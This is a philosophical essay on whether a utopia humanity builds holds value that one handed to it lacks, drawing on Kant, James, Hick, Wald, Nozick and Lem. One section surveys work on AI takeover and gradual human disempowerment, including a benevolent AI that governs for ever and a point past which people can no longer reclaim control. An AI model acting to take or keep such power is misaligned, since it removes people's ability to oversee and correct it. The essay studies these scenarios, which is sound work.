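# A utopia humanity builds and a utopia it is given: the thought experiments and how far to trust them

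## The comparison and what it is meant to test

The comparison between a built utopia and a given utopia is a thought experiment in ethics and political philosophy about two societies that are equally good to live in but differ in who made them. The people of a built utopia, or their ancestors, created it by their own efforts, while the people of a given utopia received it from another agent, such as a more advanced civilization, a god or a superintelligent machine. Many people feel that something is missing from the given utopia, and philosophers disagree about whether anything valuable is missing.

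In a concrete version of the comparison, humans have settled two planets where life is at first short, hungry and violent. On one planet, people work for four hundred years to improve it. Physicians learn to prevent infections, engineers build clean power stations, workers strike for shorter hours, two constitutions fail before a third holds, and rival states slowly dismantle their armies. On the other, a powerful visitor arrives one morning and by nightfall has provided the same medicines, power stations, laws and treaties, and the knowledge needed to run them. The visitor tells everyone the truth about what it is doing, nobody objects, and it leaves for good. Fifty years after each planet reached this condition, an observer who saw only the present could not tell them apart. On both, people live to ninety-five, nobody is poor, elections are free and nobody under fifty has seen a war.

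The comparison is meant to test whether the second planet lacks some good thing that the first one has, even if it is better overall. The gift did enormous good by sparing twenty generations the hunger and the wars. Someone could therefore think that the visitor did right, and that anyone choosing a planet to be born on should choose the second, and still think that it is worse in this one respect.

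### Making a world and being in charge of it

The second planet is usually thought to lack collective self-authorship, which a people, or humanity, has when it has made its own condition through its own choices and work. Self-authorship comes in degrees, since no society made its climate or rivers, and most have borrowed their alphabets and crops. It also depends on a "we" that spans generations. A child born on the first planet after the last treaty built none of it, and received a finished world from strangers much as a child on the second planet did. Anyone who thinks the two children differ in a way that matters has to hold that the work of the dead can belong to the living, as when people feel pride or shame about what their country did before they were born.

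Later control is a different thing. It is a matter of whether the people in a society govern its future once it exists, whoever made it. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | The people are in charge afterwards | The people are not in charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **The people made it** | The first planet: its citizens wrote the constitution and go on amending it | A people builds a good society, then hands every public decision to a machine that it cannot switch off |
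| **Another agent gave it** | The second planet: the visitor has gone, and citizens may keep or scrap whatever it left | The visitor stays and governs, kindly and well, for ever |

Comparing the two cells on the left tests collective self-authorship on its own. But people asked to imagine a utopia handed down by a superior being tend to picture the bottom right cell, where the being is still in command, and compare it with the top left. Those cells differ in both who made the utopia and who rules it, so a preference for the first planet could simply be a preference for self-rule.

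Writers on artificial intelligence have done most of the recent work on defining the loss of later control. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three conditions. Domination is another agent's illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to construct flourishing lives, including their access to food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's lack of influence over the shape of civilization. In the bottom right cell, disenfranchisement is complete, though nobody need be incapacitated. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense applies to humanity as a whole, so a world under one human dictator would not count, although almost nobody in it would have later control.

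People can hand over decisions without giving up later control, which seems to depend on whether they could take the decisions back. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides, with the players' consent and for their benefit, how the team trains and who plays where. This does not disempower the players. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, likewise doesn't treat deference as a problem in itself. Under the framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems that look after them.

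*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a shorthand score for effective human agency at a time *t*, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and a separate conditional probability that people keep meaningful agency or regain it. A society under a temporary guardian could have a low score today and a high probability of recovery. The two planets would get the same score and the same probability, because neither measure depends on who built the place. This helps show why later control and self-authorship need separate tests.

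### Final value, confounds and intuitions

Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, and final value if it is good for its own sake. A vaccine is worth having only because it prevents illness, so its value is instrumental. Happiness is the standard example of final value, since asking what it is good for seems out of place. A thing can have both kinds of value, as friendship probably does. This makes collective self-authorship hard to assess, because it has effects as well. People who built their own institutions may understand them better and defend them harder. To test whether self-authorship also has final value, we have to imagine those effects away and ask whether its absence would still be regrettable.

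A matched pair is two imagined cases that differ only in the feature being tested. Any other difference is a confound, because it could also explain the reader's judgment. If the visitor might come back and take everything away, or if the second planet's people could not repair the power stations, a reader who prefers the first planet may prefer it only for its safety or its people's competence.

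Even well-matched cases leave open why anyone's reaction to an invented story should count as evidence about value. The most defensible answer is that it counts in the same way as other evidence. A judgment supports a claim to the extent that people would be more likely to make the judgment if the claim were true than if it were false. To use invented numbers, if 80 readers in 100 would call the second planet worse if self-authorship had final value, and 70 in 100 would do so even if it had none, because they cannot help distrusting the visitor, then the judgment multiplies the odds in favour of final value by 80/70, or about 1.14. If a better version of the story removes most of the distrust, so that the 70 falls to 20 while the 80 stays the same, the judgment multiplies the odds by 4. This is why it is worth changing the cases one feature at a time.

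The reasoning assumes that moral reactions respond to value at all. Someone who thinks that upbringing or natural selection produced these reactions without regard to what is really good will set the two figures equal, and then no refinement of the story helps. But that doubt, if sound, applies to the judgment that happiness is good as much as to the judgment that self-authorship is.

The phrase "equally good to live in" can also assume too much. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) treats agency, roughly the capacity to be an effective actor in the world, as a requirement of human well-being. If having made one's own world were also part of living well, two societies that differed in this respect could not be equal in well-being, and a story that stipulated they were equal would rule out that possibility from the start. So it is safer to match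 the planets on a list (health, wealth, freedom, peace) and leave open whether the list is complete.

### Three positions

On the indifference view, a society's origin has no value of its own, and the society is as good as the lives and relations in it. People who hold this view can admit that many historical gifts went badly, but they blame faults in those gifts, which suited their recipients poorly or came with conditions. They think a gift without these faults would be as good as anything its recipients could have made. They still have to explain why the second planet bothers so many people, and they usually attribute this to confounds or bias.

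On the effects view, origin matters only as a means. People who make a thing learn how it works and have reasons to look after it, and perhaps they gain self-respect too. These benefits may be so regular that it would be foolish to ignore origin in practice. But someone who holds this view has to agree with the indifference view about the two planets as described, because if the second planet's people really have the same skills and commitment, nothing is missing.

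On the final-value view, something is missing even then, but its holders disagree about how much. Self-authorship might be a slight good that could make one of two otherwise equal worlds better but is outweighed by a single child's life, or it might be weighty enough to justify turning down large benefits. They also disagree about whom it is good for. It could make each citizen's life go better, or it could be an achievement of the society without making any individual's life better.

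The matched pair can separate the final-value view from the other two, but not the indifference view from the effects view. Those two differ only about what real gifts do to real people, so deciding between them takes evidence about those effects.

### Why the question is pressing now

For most of its history this was a question about gods and invented visitors, but work on artificial intelligence has made it more practical. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by machines. *Position* is the conference version of their longer January 2025 paper, "Gradual Disempowerment", which argues roughly as follows. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems become better and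 cheaper at nearly every role, that need disappears, and competition pushes aside whoever insists on keeping humans in place. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain economic power from the change can use it to shape policy and public opinion, which speeds up the change. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent, which they would count as an existential catastrophe.

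Much of their concern is with effects. They expect people to fare badly in the end, because human flourishing takes resources that a system with no need of humans might spend elsewhere, and they think extinction is possible. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, shares the fear and doubts that humans would survive the process for long. Some of the newer responses leave the question of value aside. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions how likely the scenario is, since it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and history would lead one to expect conflict and resistance. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, report a worry that past some threshold, the skills and institutions people would need to reclaim their decisions may no longer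 exist. If that is right, anyone who thinks the loss matters has to say so before the threshold is reached.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, considers whether a loss of autonomy would be bad even if people fared well. In his scenario, a machine acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. The result resembles a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot look after their own affairs. Krook's first listed assumption is that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. He supports it with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery in the 1850s claimed that the people they enslaved were content, a defence that a modern reader rejects at once.

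The rejection is right, but the case is a poor test of Krook's claim. The enslaved people were not happy (Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, on this point), and their owners did not act in their interests. A reader can reject the defence on those grounds alone and learn nothing about a kind guardian whose wards are well. Krook also treats autonomy as belonging to individuals. He uses "self-authorship" to mean a person forming their own desires, which the citizens of the second planet could do.

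Other work tends to assume that losing control is bad or to build that judgment into a definition. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) openly states a "normative belief" that humanity should keep and expand its agency, and suggests that readers who would rather cede it to superior machines look elsewhere. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses "existential risk" for dispositions that would increase very capable systems' autonomy and their potential to control people, whether or not such systems set out to reduce human well-being. The philosopher Sven Nyholm challenges the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites his 2022 work as an exception. Commenters on the January paper have raised the example of the aristocracy, which lost relative power in the industrial revolution, though its members did not necessarily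 become worse off and few people now regret its decline. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because other humans gained the power that the aristocrats lost. Whether AI systems would be comparable heirs depends on whether they have interests that matter morally, which is a separate dispute.

Almost all of this concerns later control. Gradual disempowerment begins in the top left cell of the table and moves to the right, as people who made their world stop being in charge of it. It also affects self-authorship, though less directly. If machines come to do most of the research and administration, later improvements are less and less the work of people, even though people built the machines. It is not obvious whether a cure found by such a machine is something humanity made or something it received.

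### What different kinds of evidence could show

Thought experiments are the only direct test of final value, because we can hold everything else equal only in imagination. The best known is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experiences they want, though none of the events they experience are real. Such cases are weakened when readers do not imagine what the writer stipulates. Novels and films describe given utopias in far more detail, but to create a plot, their makers usually have the benefactor lie or make the people bored or put them in danger. Fiction therefore helps identify the confounds, but it is a poor guide to what difference remains between a built and a given utopia once they are removed.

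Survey experiments can show how many people share an intuition, and whether they still hold it when the wording changes or the other option is presented as the status quo. If they don't, the intuition is much weaker evidence. An intuition that holds up gives the final-value view some support, though a widely shared judgment can still be wrong.

Laboratory and field studies can bear directly on the effects view by letting some groups choose a rule or project, imposing the same one on others, and comparing how the groups behave. The record of rentier states (states that live mainly on income from outside, such as oil sales), foreign aid and imposed modernization covers whole societies over decades, but the cases were not matched for comparison. The donors had interests of their own, and the recipients were often poor or divided to begin with. Research on children and pupils deals with givers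 who mean well and want the receiver to manage alone later, and these givers are the closest parallel in ordinary life to the visitor who leaves.

None of these studies can measure final value. Proof that chosen institutions last twice as long as supplied ones would not change the comparison between the two planets, because the story already assumes that both societies last. It would matter indirectly, though. The stronger and more regular the real effects of self-authorship are, the easier it is to explain why people remain suspicious of gifts in a story where they have no reason to be, and the less their suspicion supports the final-value view.

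## Philosophers and scientists who prefer the world we make ourselves

Immanuel Kant, William James, John Hick and George Wald each gave reasons for preferring a world that people struggle to make over one that is given to them finished. None of them compared two societies that differed only in their origin. So in each case, readers may agree because of something else in the story, such as danger, idleness or wounded pride.

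### Kant's species with only itself to thank

In his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant looked for a pattern in human history that no human had planned. He assumed that every natural capacity will eventually develop fully, since a useless organ would contradict the idea of a purposeful nature. Reason needs trial, practice and instruction, and one life is too short for these, so he argued that reason can develop fully only in the species, over many generations. He also assumed that nature does nothing in vain, and it gave humans hands and a mind instead of horns, claws or fangs. In his third thesis, Kant concluded that nature meant people to produce everything beyond their bare animal existence themselves, and to enjoy only the happiness they created by their own reason. Food, shelter, safety, amusement and even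 goodness of heart were to be their own work, so that if they climbed from barbarity to happiness, they would have only themselves to thank. He wrote that nature seems to have aimed more at human self-esteem than at well-being.

Kant applied this to politics too. In his fifth thesis he called establishing a perfectly just constitution humanity's greatest problem and said that humankind should solve it unaided. The problem is so hard, according to the sixth thesis, because people need a master to stop them abusing their freedom, but any master must come from the human race and so needs a master as well. The visitor to the second planet, who is just and needs no restraining, could solve this problem in a day. Kant did not consider such a visitor, but his theses imply that humanity ought to manage without one. This fits his essay on enlightenment, published the same year, in which he urged people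 to think without guardians.

In *Nature, Freedom, and Happiness*, a chapter on the third thesis, Guyer (2012) finds the essay's aim hard to interpret because its opening does not clearly explain why Kant is setting out these propositions. On any reading, though, Kant can get from humans' lack of claws to a duty of self-reliance only if nature has purposes. Biologists now explain the lack of claws without purposes, and their explanation implies nothing about what people ought to make for themselves. That leaves Kant's ranking of self-esteem above well-being, which he mostly reads into nature without defending.

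He says the ranking matters because people should make themselves worthy of well-being. But people can deserve a good thing they didn't produce. A nurse who wins the lottery after thirty years of looking after other people deserves her comfort, though she did nothing to cause it. The people of the second planet could deserve their peace in the same way, by treating each other well and looking after what they have. So if worthiness is what matters, they can have it on a planet they were given, and would lack only the credit for having built it.

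Kant also saw a difficulty about who gets the credit. Earlier generations work for the sake of later ones, and only the last will live in the finished building. He called this strange but necessary if each member of a rational species dies while the species goes on. This explains how reason could develop over time, but the last generation still has no clearer claim to the credit than the child born on the first planet after the last treaty.

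Our ancestors are also odd authors of a better world, since Kant says they worked towards it unintentionally. They wanted comfort and harmony, but they were driven forward by vanity, greed and the wish to dominate, which he thanks nature for supplying. Wars push states, against their inclinations, towards a league of nations. He even writes of a "secret plan" of nature. Because humanity does all of the work in Kant's account but makes rather few of the choices, the better world looks a good deal like a gift from nature, delivered very slowly through human labour.

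### Happy Tahitians

In his fourth thesis, Kant imagines shepherds who live in perfect contentment and affection but never develop their talents because nothing provokes them to. He thinks their lives would have hardly more worth than those of their sheep. Kant returned to the example the next year in a quarrel with his former student Johann Gottfried Herder, who held that each individual carries the measure of their happiness within them. Sikka (2020), in *On the Value of Happiness*, dates Kant's hostile review of Herder's philosophy of history to November 1785 and treats the nature of happiness as a central point of the dispute. Theories of Race's web page *Johann Gottfried von Herder* reproduces Kant's reply. Kant supposes that the happy inhabitants of Tahiti, never visited by more civilized nations, had lived in peaceful indolence for thousands of centuries. He asks whether anyone could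 then say why they should exist at all, or why happy sheep and cattle on the island would not have been just as good.

Kant's picture of Tahiti is false. Tahitians farmed, fished, fought wars and descended from some of the best navigators in the world. But even if the picture were accurate, nobody gave the Tahitians their society. They made it themselves, as much as the Prussians made Prussia. So Kant cannot be objecting to receiving a society from someone else. He objects to people who leave their abilities unused, as he also does in a passage of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, from the same year, where South Sea Islanders let their talents rust. His phrase about the Tahitians never being visited even suggests that he thought contact with outsiders would have done them good.

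Kant's sheep are a good test of whether contentment is enough to make a life worthwhile. A reader who thinks it isn't may still not care whether people built their power stations or were given them. People on the second planet study medicine, run elections and repair machines. To rank their lives lower, Kant would have to say that abilities which start from a gift count for less than abilities which start from need, and nothing in his review supports that.

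### James at Chautauqua, and the offer before creation

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, had a similar reaction to Chautauqua, a summer community for education on a lake in western New York. He describes his visit in "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture published in 1899. Chautauqua had concerts, lectures, schools and sports grounds, and no poverty, drunkenness or crime. James went for a day out of curiosity and found it so charming that he stayed for a week. When he left, he was surprised to feel relieved, and he wanted something wild and dangerous to restore the balance. He decided that Chautauqua lacked struggle, because good had won there so completely that no trace of the fight was left. He thought people have an emotional need to see that fight going on.

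Chautauqua was a small built utopia, founded by American Methodists in 1874 and organized by the people who enjoyed it. James was bored by it anyway, and he would presumably have found the first planet, fifty years after its last war, as boring as the second. His reaction therefore counts against any finished utopia, whether people built it or were given it. Kant hinted at the same worry when he warned that once states live in security, the vitality of mankind may "fall asleep". James also corrected himself within the lecture. On the train home, near Buffalo, he saw a workman high up on an iron frame and realized that ordinary labour was full of the courage he had been missing. By the end he was arguing that a significant life needs both hard effort and an ideal that the effort serves, and a utopia we were given could leave plenty of room for both.

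In *Pragmatism*, lectures he gave in Boston in late 1906 and in New York the following January, James asks his audience to imagine that the world's author offers them a choice before creation. They can join a world that is not certain to be saved, where the danger is real and the shared work will succeed only if every agent does their best. James calls accepting the healthy reply, and he thinks most people would accept because most of us have a buoyancy that such a world would suit. He calls declining morbid and attributes it to people who are tired of striving, distrust chance, and want to give up and fall into a father's arms, though he grants that everyone has such moods. These labels favor accepting before he has argued for it.

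The offer is a poor test of self-authorship, for two reasons. First, declining it leaves you out of existence rather than in a safe, finished world, so someone could accept simply because a risky life is better than no life. Second, the offer ties effort to danger, though either can exist without the other. If the author adds that it has looked ahead and seen that people will certainly do enough, the world still depends on what they do, but nobody is gambling. If instead a coin toss will decide whether the world survives, and nothing anyone does can affect the outcome, the danger is real but people don't make the result themselves.

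Danger alone isn't what attracts people to James's offer, since few would see any appeal in the coin toss. But effort that might fail is exciting in a way that effort certain to succeed is not, and his offer combines that excitement with authorship. To isolate authorship, we should compare a world that people are certain to save with a world that needs no saving. Neither my guess nor James's would be reliable here, but many people who like his offer would probably feel less strongly about this choice, and to that extent they wanted adventure rather than authorship.

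We could take the danger away and still leave people the authorship. For a result to be theirs, it has to depend on their work, but it doesn't have to be in doubt. A good baker's bread almost never fails, yet it would not exist without the baker. Someone might object that effort that can't fail makes no real difference, but that confuses whether a result depends on people's work with whether it is in doubt.

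James says he is willing to accept a world with real losses and real losers, but the losers may not be the people who were willing. A preference for hardship is easier to respect in someone who chooses it for themselves, and the twenty generations who went hungry on the first planet were never offered a choice.

### Hick and the heaven objection

John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, gave the most systematic defence of the love of struggle in his 1966 book *Evil and the God of Love*, where he tries to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. Hick thinks God wanted people to become good freely, a process he calls soul-making, whereas critics often assume that such a God would have made a comfortable world for finished creatures, as a kind owner builds a comfortable cage for a pet. Hick holds that a person who has become good by facing temptations and choosing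 rightly is good in a richer and more valuable sense than one who was good from the first moment. This process requires real dangers and real temptations. If every falling climber floated gently to the ground and every bullet melted into air, nobody could be brave, and nobody would have any reason to be kind.

The argument depends on this value judgment, which Hick thought reasonable but admitted he couldn't prove. Some of its appeal comes from a confound, because we expect tested people to be more reliable than untested ones, and perhaps to understand better why they act as they do. To remove the confound, we can imagine two equally patient nurses. One became patient over years of losing her temper and trying again. The other woke up that way one morning, and we stipulate that she is just as steady and understands patience just as well. Their patients get the same care. We can still give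 only the first nurse credit for her patience, and many people will feel that this makes her character better, while others will feel that it makes her story better.

The objection from heaven starts from Hick's own belief that people in heaven are good, free and happy, and no longer struggle. If that is the best condition people can be in, the best condition does not include struggle. And if people there are free yet never do wrong, God could apparently have created everyone in that state and spared them the struggle.

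Hick's side has a good answer, which is that the people in heaven earned their goodness, while creatures placed there at the start would have only a copy of it. This applies the final-value view to persons, since the two groups differ only in their history. Anyone who gives this answer also has to account for infants who die before they can choose anything. Hick believed that soul-making continues after death for those who have not completed it, so he could say that these infants complete it later. God's own goodness is harder to account for, because Christians regard it as the highest there is, yet God did not earn it by resisting temptation. A believer therefore can't say that unearned goodness is always the lesser kind, and has to explain why earning it matters only for creatures.

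Hick also discussed the suggestion that God could have made people who always freely choose what is right, and compared it to hypnosis. A patient who carries out a hypnotist's suggestion may feel entirely free, but if the hypnotist planted the patient's trust in him, that trust is worthless to the hypnotist. The comparison counts against a benefactor who shapes its beneficiaries' minds, but not against the visitor to the second planet, who left medicines and treaties and did not change anyone's character.

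Hick's argument gives little reason to prefer one planet to the other. The kind of goodness he values belongs to individuals and cannot be inherited, so a child on the first planet gets no virtue from an ancestor who went on strike for shorter hours. Children on both planets have to form their own characters, by learning to master their tempers and by standing by their friends or betraying them. Hick could object that peace and plenty leave them too few serious tests, but that objection applies equally to both planets because they have the same plenty.

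### Wald and the umbilical cord

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1967 for his work on vision, came closest to comparing the same benefit obtained in two ways. He spoke at a public symposium on life beyond Earth, held by Boston University and NASA on 20 November 1972. The chairman, the astronomer Richard Berendzen, published the transcript as *Life Beyond Earth and the Mind of Man* (1973). Another astronomer said that he would ask an alien civilization for a cure for cancer and the secret of controlled fusion. Wald replied that humans might find both themselves one day, and that he would be proud if they did, but that receiving the same information passively from space would be "altogether different". He said that science aims at understanding, which people have "sweated out", and that a steady transmission from a superior civilization would leave humanity attached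 to it "as by an umbilical cord", a nightmare as terrifying as any he could imagine.

The cure is the same in both cases, which removes many of the usual confounds. But Wald worried that a continuous transmission would supersede all further human effort to understand. When the physicist Philip Morrison asked him what there was to worry about, Wald replied by asking what people would do when everything they were proud of turned out to be "unimaginably inferior" to what others knew and did. He compared humanity to dogs and wondered whether dogs feel proud to be men's dogs.

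A person can have either of these worries without the other. If astronomers learned only that a far more advanced civilization exists, and it never sent a useful fact, human research would carry on as before but the humiliation would remain. Wald found the bare thought that such civilizations exist "a little terrifying", so some of his distress had nothing to do with receiving anything. If instead a geologist found the cure for cancer in a pattern of crystals that had formed by chance, there would be no superior mind to feel humiliated by, but nobody would have worked the cure out. Someone who would feel deflated by the crystals has the first worry, while someone who would be delighted by them but depressed by the aliens has the second.

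Effort can also become unnecessary without a gift. Human scientists might one day finish biology by themselves, and their grandchildren would then have no more left to discover than if the answers had come by radio. The difference would be the grandchildren's share in the credit, if they have one.

Berendzen answered that a cancer patient would not care whether the cure came from a Boston hospital or from the star Tau Ceti. He conceded that instant knowledge might rob people of the benefits of their own curiosity. The patient is right about what the cure is worth to her, but she also wouldn't care if one laboratory had stolen it from another, so her indifference can't show that only a discovery's use matters. It does show how strong Wald's reasons would have to be to justify waiting for people to find the cure themselves.

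Morrison thought that Wald saw the transmission as "a kind of cheating", and replied that interpreting it would be too much work for that. He expected a flood of material, perhaps the equivalent of ten thousand books a year, from beings so alien that scholars would spend generations interpreting it. He compared it to the roughly ten thousand books that survive from the Greek world, which shaped modern Europe through the people who studied them. Wald's successors would still be testing whether the aliens were right. The message would then be less of a gift, since people would have to build their own understanding from it. Morrison's reply leaves open what Wald should think of a message that was easy to read. Wald replied that the interpreters would have an interesting time and good jobs, but that he worried about the rest of mankind. But most people already receive science from others who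 did the work. Wald himself would have been proud of a cure that other people found, so he assumed that the public can share pride in human discoveries, and it is unclear why they couldn't also take pride in understanding alien ones.

The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, also cited the Greeks but drew a hopeful conclusion. He feared that any civilization left to itself, if it survived its own weapons and growth, would have to regulate itself so tightly that it stagnated, perhaps irreversibly. Radio contact could prevent this by bringing stimulation and competition with rivals too far away to do harm. His argument works best if the rivals are close enough to us in ability to be worth competing with. Wald imagined senders who might be a million years ahead, and competing with them could be as discouraging as Wald feared.

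The astronomer Carl Sagan responded to the worry about humiliation. He asked Wald to imagine that the aliens had beaten him to his results on vitamin A, and said, "So what?" As a student, Sagan had opened textbooks full of other people's discoveries, and it had not upset him. This is a fair answer to the dog comparison. It answers the worry about superseded effort less well, because students read textbooks in the hope of adding to them. A student who learned that the textbook contained everything anyone would ever discover might well feel what Wald felt.

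Krister Stendahl, the dean of Harvard's divinity school, thought that people should know their importance without basing it on the illusion that they are unique, and he did not feel threatened. His is probably the best reply to the humiliation, since being outclassed does not diminish what anyone has done.

Wald replied, without really answering Sagan, that the world's crisis was one of decision, not information, since people already knew enough to begin dealing with nuclear weapons, overpopulation and pollution, yet were not doing so. He may have been right, but his point weakens his first speech, because if the hard part is deciding and acting, a library from space would leave most of the human enterprise still to do.

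### What the preference of a few thinkers is worth

James gives the most obvious reason for caution in the first lecture of *Pragmatism*, where he says that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of his objective premises, and that nobody admits it in debate. His healthy and morbid replies are reports of temperament almost by definition. The other three had their own reasons to like struggle. Kant took the rivalry that torments mankind as a possible sign of a wise creator, and Hick was defending God against the charge of having made a cruel world. People who need to explain why a benevolent power did not give us a good world have a motive for thinking that giving it to us would have spoiled it. Wald had spent his life on discovery and had won a Nobel Prize for it.

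As with the two planets, the weight of Hick's and Wald's testimony depends on how likely each would have been to express the preference if self-authorship had no final value. Hick would surely have been very likely to, and Wald not much less so, so their testimony moves the odds only a little. Thinkers who feel nothing missing from a given world also have less reason to write about it, so the preference may look more common among philosophers than it is. At the Boston symposium, which included people with other interests, four of the other five speakers either rejected Wald's fear or did not share it, and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu worried mostly about what humans would do to the aliens. Berendzen picked the panel for its differences, so it was not a representative sample, but it is a useful corrective.

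The four also disagree about what would be missing. For Kant it is the self-esteem of the species, for James the part each person plays in a shared and risky enterprise, for Hick the worth of an individual's character, and for Wald the pride of working things out. Only Kant and Wald are concerned with humanity's collective achievement, so only they offer independent support for the value of collective self-authorship, and Kant thought that nature had planned the achievement.

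Still, a preference that people keep after arguing about it deserves more weight than a first reaction, and Wald kept his through an afternoon of good objections. He also compared the same cure from two sources, so the confounds do not entirely explain his preference. But he did not say how many patients he would let die while human researchers found the cure themselves. Until someone who shares his view does, it could mean anything from slight regret at receiving the cure to a reason for switching off the telescope.

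## The experience machine applied to a whole civilization

Wald's cure for cancer would have worked whether it came from a laboratory or from space. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a device that could give a scientist the experience of finding the cure while no cure existed and no patient got better. His experience machine could help show what might be wrong with a given utopia, because both supply what people want without the work. But the machine also cuts people off from reality, which the visitor to the second planet did not do.

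### Nozick's three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) supposed that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. While inside, you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

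If we cared only about how our lives feel from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse to plug in, since the machine can make a life feel as good as its user likes. Nozick thought we would refuse, and concluded that something else matters to us. He gave three reasons for refusing. We want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, and Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide. And we want to be open to a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

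Nozick then imagined other machines, each supplying something the previous one lacked. The transformation machine turns its users into whatever sort of people they want to be, so long as they remain themselves. Nozick was sure that nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then enter the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and character. Perhaps we want to make a difference to the world. The result machine therefore produces in the real world any result its user would have produced, such as a novel that people can read, and adds the user's share to any joint activity.

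Nozick didn't say outright that we would refuse the result machine, although *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”*, a set of university teaching notes, reports that he did. He said the most disturbing thing about all these machines is that they live our lives for us, and that perhaps we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality. He used the machines to challenge the idea that animals' felt experiences are the only limit on what people may do to them, and he left the details aside. The summary of *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), a chapter in a handbook on Nozick's book, suggests the passage works as a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it.

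People's refusal to enter the machine is also weaker evidence about what is valuable than it seems. They may refuse because they distrust the machine or prefer whatever life they already have, and in survey experiments many answers change when the scenario changes which life people start in.

### Everyone goes in

Nozick first told his readers to ignore the problem of who would service the experience machines if everyone plugged in. When he returned to the example in *The Examined Life* (1989), he solved the problem by having friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines to everybody. The later version therefore describes a gift to all of humanity, though what the beings give is an illusion.

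If everyone enters a private world, some reasons for refusing disappear. Nobody abandons a friend or a patient, because the friends and patients have gone in too. Only animals and people not yet born could still have a claim on anyone to stay. The loss of real activity remains, and it is arguably worse than when one person plugs in, since other people then go on writing novels and caring for the sick. Once everyone has entered, nobody writes real novels, even if billions of people happily experience writing them.

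Upkeep is a confound in this thought experiment. If people took turns at maintenance, some would always be living an ordinary life outside. If aliens or automatic systems did the work, the people in the tanks could not repair anything, leave or even find out that something had gone wrong. Readers who recoil from the tanks may be reacting to this helplessness, which a society can also suffer in the real world.

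A civilization's decision to enter the machine is harder to defend if children will be born inside, because they won't have chosen it as the adults did. Nobody chooses to be born into the real world either, but a child there can at least discover where they are. In the 1989 version, Nozick asked whether we would wish our children a life of satisfactions that all depended on deceptions they would never detect. He thought few of us would call it wonderful. Parents who would happily plug themselves in might well hesitate to choose this for their children.

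Nozick also considered a machine that gives everyone matching parts of one shared illusion. He thought this less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable. How much sharing helps depends on whether the people inside can act. Nozick doubted that anyone on the machine would make choices at all, and two people who live out matching scripts never really meet. But if the machine supplies only the surroundings and leaves everyone free to speak and act, the friendships inside are real. If a million people spend ten years arguing about how to share out the simulated land and finally agree on a constitution, they have governed themselves, though they are badly wrong about what the land is.

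Their society would have a good deal of collective self-authorship but very little contact with reality, whereas the second planet has full contact with reality but very little self-authorship. A society can have one with very little of the other, so disliking the loss of one is no evidence about the value of the other.

This way of taking a case apart resembles the method of the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, who discusses dreamworlds in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984), a book about possible human futures. Glover set out to describe possibilities that separate different values, and to ask readers which of those values matter. He hoped readers would agree with him but expected that many would not, and thought they would at least see more clearly what they did not believe. Someone who would enter a shared world but not a private one has learned that company matters more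 to them than the truth about their surroundings.

### Lem's sealed civilizations

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had worked through much of this ten years before Nozick. In *Summa Technologiae*, a book of speculation about technology, Lem (1964) used the word "phantomatics" for artificial realities that people cannot tell from the real one. He began with a man smelling a rose on a veranda. If engineers recorded every impulse in the man's sensory nerves and played the recording back to him in a dark bath, he would seem to be on the veranda again. But if he tried to get up and walk into the garden, the recording would not change, just as a play does not change when a spectator shouts advice to Romeo. Lem did not count this as phantomatics, which has to respond to what the person does.

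Because Lem's users act, they bring their own abilities with them. A bank clerk can have Napoleon's face and Napoleon's marshals, but he can't talk to the marshals in French unless he already speaks it. A would-be writer without the talent for great poems can still win the Nobel Prize and have such poems delivered to his desk, but he won't have written them. Likewise, a man outside the machine who published a stranger's poems under his own name would have real readers but still not be a poet.

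Lem thought that a phantomatic world could hold only one real person, so its user would be alone. He considered a planet-wide machine, the "Superphantomat", which would keep everyone connected for life while automatic devices fed their bodies. He judged it impossible because such a civilization would last only one generation, which he called a pleasant suicide. But that doesn't make it impossible, since people can take a path that ends badly. Devices able to sustain bodies for a lifetime might also be able to produce and raise children, in which case the civilization would survive and later generations would know only life in the machine.

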